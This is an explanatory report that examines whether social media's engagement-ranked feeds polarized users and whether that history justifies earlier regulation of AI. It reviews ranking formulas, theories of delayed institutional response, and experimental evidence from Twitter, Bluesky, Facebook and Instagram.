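# Lessons from social media for AI: polarization, delayed response and how institutions can keep pace

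## The argument from social media to AI, and the ideas it rests on

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter (now X) let people publish to one another and give each user a personal stream of posts, called a feed. Many people believe that these feeds divided societies and did other kinds of harm for years before anyone responded. Since 2023, politicians, campaigners and former platform staff have drawn on that history to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will do similar damage faster, so institutions should act sooner this time. They have in mind especially generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT.

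That argument combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others. Most of them depend on how social media feeds work, so the feeds come first.

### From newest first to most engaging first

Early feeds were reverse-chronological. They put the newest posts from the accounts a user followed at the top, so two people who followed the same accounts saw the same posts in the same order. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and prominent critic of the platforms, described Myspace and early Facebook as relatively harmless in his Atlantic essay *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (2022). He dated the important changes to the several years after 2009.

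Facebook stopped showing posts in chronological order before Twitter and Instagram did. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Instagram Reordering Chronological Feed* (2016) dates the change to 2011, while other accounts put it in 2009. Twitter announced a ranked feed in early 2016, and Instagram followed on 15 March. In *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), Instagram told users that they were missing 70 percent of their feeds on average. It said it would now order posts by how likely each was to interest them, their relationship with the poster and how recent the post was. Past behaviour is the obvious basis for estimating interest. Bailey (2016), in *Instagram says it will show posts in order of 'relevance'*, reported that Facebook's formula already took account of how a user had responded to similar posts.

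The industry calls those responses engagement, meaning measurable actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by how likely each post is to make the user act on it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains that companies tune feeds for engagement, session length and return visits because these indicate attention, which they can sell to advertisers. But a click records only what someone did, so researchers distinguish revealed preferences, what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, what people say they want to see. The two can differ, for example when someone reads a long quarrel between strangers but would say they don't want to see such posts.

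### What a polarization score measures

In this debate, "polarization" usually means affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side. The word can also mean increased disagreement about policy, but affective polarization can grow even while views on taxes or immigration stay the same.

Researchers usually measure how people feel about each party with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If a Democrat rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25, that person's polarization score is the gap, 55 points. Researchers average these gaps over a sample. If the same Democrat leaves a platform for a month and then rates Republicans 29, the score falls to 51. It would also fall to 51 if the rating of Republicans stayed at 25 and the rating of Democrats dropped to 76, but then the person would not have warmed to Republicans. So it matters whether a study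 reports the gap or the rating of the opposing party alone.

Researchers compare results across different scales by dividing each change by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the four-point fall above is 0.16 s.d. An effect of 0.1 s.d. counts as small.

### Six claims

Laid out in order, the argument from social media to AI runs like this:

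1. Ranking a feed by engagement favours divisive posts.
2. Exposure to those posts changes people.
3. The harm came well before an effective response.
4. AI systems share the features of social media that did the harm.
5. AI is spreading faster than social media did.
6. Institutions should therefore act earlier on AI than they did on social media.

Each of these ideas can be wrong independently of the others. The claim about ranking could be wrong because users choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see an angry feed in any order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of Twitter's ranking, notes that earlier research often did not control for whom people followed. Even if ranking does favour hostile posts, those posts may not change readers' views, because readers had already made up their minds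 or get most of their political information elsewhere.

The claim that the response came late depends on both of these, since nobody can respond late to a harm that never happened. That claim could still be true of another harm, such as the abuse of children online, even if feeds turned out to have little effect on political hatred.

The two claims about AI raise different doubts. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list five attributes they think AI shares with social media, but a shared attribute matters here only if it helped cause the damage social media did. As for speed, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect society far more slowly than its technical progress suggests.

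The argument depends on all five of its factual claims being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. The claims are not independent, so this figure only illustrates why the argument shouldn't be judged by how plausible each step sounds.

The recommendation to act early can be wrong even if every other link in the argument holds, because an early law can be a bad one. It can also be right even if a link fails. Early action on AI might be justified because AI helps people mount cyberattacks, for example, whatever effect Facebook had on American politics. Refuting one link therefore weakens this argument for acting early but doesn't affect the others.

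### Who has made the comparison

The comparison reached a wide audience within about three months in 2023. Shortly before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, and had made their case against social media in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software predicted what would keep each person scrolling. Raskin calls that stage "curation AI" and the new generative systems "creation AI".

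Harris and Raskin argued that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends badly without coordination. With social media, the race was for attention. By the time people saw the results, journalism, elections and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, which made regulation hard. Harris and Raskin wanted action on AI before the same thing happened.

The talk is weaker on the early steps of the argument. Harris said that the first contact had been enough to "break humanity", listed polarization and the breakdown of democracy among the results, and stated as fact that YouTube's recommendations had sent people down "rabbit holes". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* treats the rabbit holes as a common hypothesis. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, complained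 instead that the speakers could discuss the race without discussing the political economy behind it.

On 5 May came Haidt and Schmidt (2023), in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Their main argument differs from Harris and Raskin's in a way that is easy to miss: they feared what AI would do *through* social media. Haidt's own summary, *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, lists four threats:

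- floods of false or worthless content
- personalized "super-influencers" working for companies, criminals or foreign agents
- feeds that children find more addictive
- an advantage for authoritarian governments over democracies

None of these requires a chatbot to resemble a feed. Haidt draws the historical parallel only at the end, where he calls social media a disaster that spread with almost no regulation and says generative AI is spreading far more quickly. Ravi Iyer, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, accepts the diagnosis in *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* but considers the proposed remedies insufficient.

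Eleven days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and that it now had an obligation to act on AI before its risks became real (Justin Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). The failures he named were online predators and toxic content that exploits children. He did not mention political division in those remarks. People who agree that governments failed on social media may have different failures in mind, and evidence about one failure is not evidence about the others.

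Not all these voices were independent. Later that month, Carlton and Neikrie (2023), in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform*, warned as Harris and Raskin had that there was little time before AI became too entangled with society to hold to account. Camille Carlton worked for Harris and Raskin's organization, and Jamie Neikrie for a campaign to reform social media. People who had spent years on the platforms' harms were well placed to see a resemblance, but they had also already made up their minds about the first two links.

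More recent versions of the argument come from trust and safety, the branch of the industry that writes and enforces rules against abuse. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) drew on work at TikTok to argue that AI companies could reuse two decades of lessons but have less time to correct mistakes. Vykhrest also acknowledged that haste can produce bad law, and described NetzDG, Germany's law on illegal online speech, as an excessively blunt product of crisis.

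Carozza and Nossel (2025) wrote *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* as members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. They too wanted AI companies to learn from platforms, but noted that social media moderators deal mainly with what users post, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and US law probably gives companies less protection for such answers.

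### Three older ideas about delay

In 1922, long before social media, the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term cultural lag to describe how societies adjust late to new machines. He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from adaptive culture, meaning the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to those things. Material culture usually changes first, and the lag is the time adaptive culture takes to catch up.

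Ogburn's main example is accidents at work. While most people farmed or worked by hand, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways multiplied the accidents, and the courts developed defences that made such suits very hard to win. One of them cleared the employer if a fellow worker had caused the injury. Workmen's compensation, which paid the injured almost automatically, took hold in the American states only around 1915. Ogburn judged that the country had needed it since sometime between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century. He estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910, though he applied a later accident rate to the earlier decades.

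Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay in the United States. Ogburn attributed it partly to the fact that workers felt the need for compensation, but society as a whole had to pass the law. Once the first state laws took effect, the rest came quickly, and by January 1922 only six of the 48 states had no such law.

This report uses "response lag" to mean the time between a technology's wide use, or the first sign of a harm, and an effective response. The term is related to Ogburn's measure and has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the starting point, though Ogburn could at least estimate deaths. He also cautioned that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, because the reform may be a poor one.

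Ogburn measured delay after the event. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked why people do not act in time. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this rarely happens. Early on, they know too little to justify control. Later, as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too many other things depended on cars as they were.

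The period of ignorance about social media may have lasted well beyond its early days. In *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy*, Haidt estimates that a study takes a couple of years, reviews of many studies take five or more, and agreement among scholars sometimes takes decades, while platforms can change dramatically in a few years. Haidt offers this as a reason why research might miss a real harm, but it is an equally good reason to worry that people have come to believe in the harm before research has established it.

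Collingridge answered the dilemma by proposing that people stop relying on prediction and favour decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of that flexibility is worth buying. But he argued that ignorance is not usually so complete. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

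The case for learning from social media depends on AI being similar enough for the lessons to apply. Genus and Stirling suggest that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when the details of a new technology are still unknown. This would ease Collingridge's dilemma if AI belongs in the same class as social media, but if it doesn't, the precedent could lead regulators to target the wrong harms.

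The third idea, the pacing problem, is that the gap tends to widen. The writer Larry Downes, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." "The Pacing Problem" became the subtitle of a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, which grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. In its introduction, Andrew Askland observes that rules on information technology often address a version of the technology that is already out of date.

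The US Clean Air Act shows how a law can fall out of date. In 1990 Congress tied a scale of penalties to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required regulators to review the limit every five years. When they changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer fit it, and years of litigation followed. Courts can also fall behind. In 2001 a US appeals court ruling on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

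Downes's contrast between technology and law is imprecise. Engineers can count transistors and show that the number doubles, but that doubling does not double the number of laws a country needs. Some of the slowness in lawmaking is also deliberate. At Blumenthal's hearing, Senator Dick Durbin reminded colleagues that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down and take a harder look.

A deeper objection applies to Ogburn as well. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes public figures who treat AI as an independent force that everyone else must adapt to, when most scholars of technology hold that people shape technology throughout its development. Instagram's feed, for example, stopped being chronological because the company decided to change it, and it announced the decision in advance.

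## How ranking for engagement promotes divisive posts

A platform that stops showing posts in chronological order needs another way to rank them. Most large platforms use much the same method, and Twitter (now X) has published enough of its version for outsiders to follow the steps.

### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens X, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows, and others are strangers' posts that resemble what the person has responded to before. X published the code and settings behind its main feed in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walkthrough of that code, describes a process that starts with a few thousand candidates and ends with 35 posts in the feed.

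Next, a model trained on past behaviour makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Most are probabilities that this particular reader will take some action, such as liking the post, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

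Finally, X adjusts some of the scores and sorts the posts by the result. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the reader doesn't follow by 0.75, for example, and lowers the score of each further post by the same author so that one busy account can't fill the screen.

X's ranking formula applies each weight to the chance that a particular reader will respond to a post in a given way. In the current settings, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report to the moderators has a weight of −234. The chance that a reader will report a post is usually tiny, so the weight has to be large to make any difference. Many people concluded from these weights that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula doesn't count likes or reports.

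Twitter first published its engagement weights in 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release. Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because staff adjusted them often. It did not release the trained models that make the predictions, because doing so would have violated users' privacy. Without those models, nobody outside Twitter could check why a given tweet had reached a given person.

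### A calm post and a hostile one

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 weights for a like, a retweet and a reply. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Calm post | Hostile post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
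| **Score** | | **0.1375** | **0.435** |

The calm post scores 0.05 for likes, 0.02 for retweets and 0.0675 for replies, a total of 0.1375. The hostile post scores only 0.03 for likes and retweets together, but its replies add 0.405, bringing its total to 0.435. It ranks first because readers argue with it, even though they like and share it less.

If the company lowers the reply weight to 1, the calm post scores 0.075 and the hostile post 0.06, so the order reverses even though the posts and readers are the same. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 1.6.

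Twitter gave an even larger weight, 75, to a reply that the tweet's author then responds to, according to PostEverywhere, a software vendor that reproduces the table. This rewards a friendly conversation and an ongoing argument equally. A report lowers a post's score, with a weight of −369. If the hostile post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported, its score falls by 0.369, which puts it below the calm one.

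Whether the formula favours hostile posts depends on how often people reply to them compared with how often they report them or ask to see fewer like them, and only measurements of real feeds can settle that. A post's score also doesn't directly determine how many people see it. Narayanan points out that reach depends on a feedback loop, because people's reactions to a post affect whom the system shows it to next.

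### Facebook's 2018 change

In early 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". It moved weight from passive signals such as clicks to active ones such as shares and reactions. Facebook's internal documents, some of which record staff warnings about the change, also describe extra credit for "downstream" interactions, meaning the later reshares and reactions that a post sets off. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said at the time that news people shared and talked about would gain distribution, while news they only read would lose it.

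*Ranking for engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), presents a mathematical model of such a change. In the model, people's opinions on a question and the available news items both follow a bell curve centered on the truth. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity. A click followed by a like or a share, which the model calls a "highlight", adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the weight the platform gives to highlights. More popular items are ranked higher, and higher-ranked items attract more clicks.

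The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions, that people highlight only items close to their own opinion and that people with extreme opinions highlight more often. In the simplest version of the model's equation, someone half a standard deviation from the centre highlights about 12 percent of the items they click on and agree with, while someone two standard deviations from the centre highlights 86 percent.

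In the long run, the clicks on items at position *y* are proportional to

(1 + η × μ(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

where *f*(*y*) is how common such items are and μ(*y*) measures how readily people highlight them. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items and peak at the truth. As η grows, the items that committed people endorse pull ahead, and the single peak starts to split into two, one on each side. Engagement rises, the average item people read is further from the truth, and the two camps read more different things.

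Here, supporters push an extreme post up the ranking by endorsing it, whereas in the Twitter example opponents push a hostile post up by arguing with it. A platform that gave replies less weight would address the effect of those arguments but not the effect of endorsements.

The model's result depends on the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more content than moderates do. The economists cite much research supporting this, but if moderates did most of the sharing, the same model would predict an advantage for moderate views. They also compared surveys from Italy and the United States before and after the change. People who relied on the internet, and on Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to report extreme positions and showed more affective polarization relative to people who did not. This fits the model, but nobody assigned people to use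 Facebook at random, so anything else that affected heavy users differently around 2018 could produce the same pattern.

### What researchers found in real feeds

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its weights. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed in random order. Because both lists belonged to the same person at the same time, a participant's choice to follow angry accounts could not by itself explain a difference between them.

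The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 s.d. each. The biggest difference was in anger, which political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more strongly by 0.75 s.d. The effects on readers' own feelings were smaller. Ranked tweets left them feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 s.d. and better about their own by 0.08 s.d. Readers gave these responses to single tweets right after reading them, so the results can't show a lasting change in attitudes.

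Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For politics, then, people's stated preferences conflicted with those their behavior revealed.

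The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The comparison with the chronological feed could also understate the effect of ranking. If people had already learned from years of ranking to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in both feeds.

The ranked feeds were less one-sided than the chronological ones. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data for 376 participants, split equally between left- and right-leaning. They measured how much people saw the same accounts as others on their own side, on a scale where 0 means no sorting by party. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06. The ranked feeds also concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones.

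Accounts that posted more agitating material tended to gain visibility from ranking. Right-leaning accounts also gained, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that Twitter's ranking left users less isolated from the other political side than their own choices did, while showing them angrier posts.

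An audit of this kind records one moment. To study a feed's effects over weeks, researchers need to control its ranking, which they can do on the social network Bluesky because anyone can build a feed for it. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was reverse-chronological, one imitated the engagement-based ranking of the big platforms, and one used the researchers' own design.

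The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase of roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. The second figure fits only outrage, since Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3 percent increase in political posts after the election. Toxic posts increased by 13 to 17 percent, or roughly one more in every hundred posts, since only about 6 percent of posts on Bluesky were toxic to begin with.

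Participants didn't post, like or share differently because of the feed they had. The study could rule out large changes in how people engaged with toxic and emotional posts, but not small ones. Brady and colleagues found that only 13.6 percent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and that the top 5 percent produced three quarters of all such engagement. A feed can therefore fill up with hostile posts even for people who never react to them, because a few very active users supply the reactions and the system uses those reactions to predict what will interest others.

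People on the engagement-based feed came to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party, but the researchers detected no change in participants' own positions on issues. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers could only approximate commercial ranking, so the exact percentages may not apply to Facebook or X.

The study closest to the worked example is *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), which examines X itself. In September and October 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users, surveyed them on 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and scored the values that posts expressed. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*).

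X's feed seems to promote divisive posts because of what it learns from replies. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, and liked and reposted similar material, but they replied to posts that clashed with those values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, yet the feed appeared to learn more from them than from more common actions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein did not know whether this was because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats argue more.

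The study was observational, so the researchers inferred the role of replies without testing it. Values can also clash without hostility. The researchers wrote in Stuff that the feed was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and people can write about those subjects without insulting anyone.

But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported their explanation. Bier responded that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. Bier said that X had since given this prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 for their original posts, which makes it four times as large. This raises friends' posts relative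 to strangers' but does not make an angry reply to a stranger count for less. The size of the fall in ragebait rests on Bier's word, but Bier had little reason to invent the admission that X's own ranking had contributed to the problem.

### Other ways to rank, and what they cost

If ranking by what people do brings up posts they say they don't want, an obvious remedy is to rank by what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten with the highest scores. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

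But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. People apparently object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side. A feed that follows their stated wishes could also leave them with less contact with the other side than engagement-based ranking does. Ranking by stated wishes also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

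The researchers got better results with a small adjustment, choosing the tweet without hostility to the other side when a reader had rated two equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more of their own side's tweets. Both tests drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so few civil tweets from the other side may have been available.

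A related idea is to let users choose which values they want to see in their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people weight each of a list of basic human values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people used these controls to build feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein, whose team has built a similar browser extension, worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that agree with the values they already hold.

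The third feed in the Bluesky experiment, which its designers called "diversified extremity", did not use users' preferences. It ranked unusually prolific posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it cut the combined amount of moral, emotional and group-related content by 6 or 7 percent. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement-based feed, although they rated the individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. The feed did not significantly change how much hostility people perceived between the parties.

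According to the study's supplementary guide, this feed filtered posts by toxicity and constructiveness, with the aim of removing personal attacks while leaving strong moral opinions. Part of the drop in toxicity therefore came directly from this filtering. Kellogg Insight instead describes the feed as only showing less from the loudest accounts, without judging content. But someone has to decide what counts as toxic, and on a commercial platform that would be the company or its regulator.

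It is less clear how much money a platform would lose by promoting fewer divisive posts. Brady concludes that the trade-off between reducing divisive content and satisfying users may be overstated. But Germano and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which curbing toxic content reduced engagement. The two findings are compatible, since people can enjoy a service more and use it less, but advertising revenue depends on use. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, perhaps at a higher rate for political posts than for entertainment. In their model, the tax makes it more profitable for platforms to give likes and shares less weight in ranking. They have no evidence yet of how real companies would respond.

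### Whether the same thing would happen without ranking

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content as one of three common misperceptions. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they sought those channels out. In an experiment on about two million users, Twitter staff and academics gave a random group a chronological feed. They found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme political groups.

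For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform with 500 computer agents as users. Each agent had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, determined what each agent posted and reposted, and whom it followed, over 10,000 steps. The platform had no sophisticated recommendation system.

Familiar problems appeared anyway. The agents overwhelmingly followed others on their own political side. Ten percent of posts received 90 percent of reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that these problems may come from the basic design of social media, where people repost what stirs their emotions and those reposts determine who gains followers.

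Their basic platform did use a crude form of engagement-based ranking, though. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, and five of those were popular posts by accounts it did not follow. The basic version therefore can't show what happens without such ranking.

A better test is the variant in which those five posts were the newest. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed agent had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the agents still mostly followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when there are no popular posts around them. Of the six changes, only a feed that favoured reasoned and empathetic posts clearly weakened the link, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

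A simulation like this can show that reposting and following alone are enough to separate the parties and favour partisans when agents behave this way. It can't show that real people behave this way, or how much of the hostility on a real platform comes from this process. Language models may exaggerate partisanship because they learned stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans from their training text. The main results also come from only five runs, and in one of them the correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.01.

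The simulation and the audits also measured different things. Larooij and Törnberg looked at who gains followers and reposts as a network grows. The Twitter audit took people's existing networks as given and measured which posts ranking moved to the top, which included more hostile ones. Both results can be true. If they are, returning to chronological order would remove some hostile posts from people's feeds but leave much of the division in place. Neither the February 2023 audit nor the eight-week Bluesky study lasted long enough to show whether years of ranking change which accounts people follow.

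## Whether feeds change how people see the other side

A feed can show people hostile posts without making them more hostile. To test whether it does, researchers randomly assign some people to a different feed or no feed, then later ask everyone how they feel about the other party. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the feed.

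The largest experiments of this kind found almost no effect on feelings towards the other side. Some smaller ones found effects, though not always on the same attitudes.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid the costs and its staff helped to design the studies. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Prithvi Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

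Some critics had proposed a return to the reverse-chronological feed, and Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave randomly chosen users such a feed from late September to late December and left the others with the normal one. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

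People given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer reports that on Facebook the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Neither affective polarization nor disagreement over policy changed significantly.

Another experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Reshares are how posts go viral, so they were a plausible cause of polarization. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. Again, the researchers detected no change in polarization.

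A third team tested the "echo chamber" idea, that people grow more extreme because they hear mainly from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the comparison group.

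None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. The researchers calculated that the study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as very ideological users or those with little political knowledge, and none of these 272 tests found a significant effect.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Facebook may be too small a part of people's political lives. Only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed concerned politics. They also acknowledge that, for ethical reasons, their study reduced like-minded content but never increased it, and that adding such content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them.

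Political advertising did not appear to have a larger effect. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment in which the Meta project removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. The samples were 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Most presidential ads targeted the candidates' own supporters, and removing political ads had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout.

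### Leaving the platform altogether

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks and compare them with those who stay. Leaving removes every part of the platform at once, including the ranking, the accounts people follow and the arguments in the comments.

The largest of these experiments was also part of the Meta project. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week, so the comparison covers five weeks.

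The researchers measured affective polarization by averaging three gaps between how people rated their own party and the other party: how much they liked each party's supporters, how much they liked its candidates, and how smart they thought its members were. Leaving Facebook reduced this score by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030.

The Facebook result was not statistically significant after the correction the researchers had planned in advance for testing eight main outcomes. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will appear significant by chance. Without the correction, the result would have narrowly passed the usual test. The data are consistent with any reduction from almost nothing up to 0.062 standard deviations, so the best estimate is a very small reduction rather than zero.

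Leaving Facebook did reduce people's participation in politics, by 0.167 s.d., mostly because they stopped posting about it and signing petitions online. It also made them worse at recognizing recent news events, by about 0.1 s.d. They spent some of their former Facebook time on other social media apps, so the experiment does not compare life with social media to life without it.

An earlier study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists, 2020), had seemed to find a larger effect. It randomized 2,897 people and paid some of them to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving reduced an overall index of political polarization, and the clear result was a fall of 0.10 s.d. in disagreement over issues. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 s.d., which was not statistically significant, though people often cite the study as evidence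 that Facebook makes Americans hate each other.

The two deactivation studies don't contradict each other on affective polarization, because the 2018 estimate lies just inside the range consistent with the 2020 data. They do differ on issue polarization, where the later study ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because a presidential election surrounds people with politics whether or not they use Facebook, and because the two studies asked about different issues.

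In Bosnia and Herzegovina, deactivating Facebook made people think slightly worse of other ethnic groups. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment with a few hundred users during the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. They had expected deactivation to improve people's views of other groups. The negative effect seemed to occur mainly among people living in areas where nearly everyone belonged to the same ethnic group.

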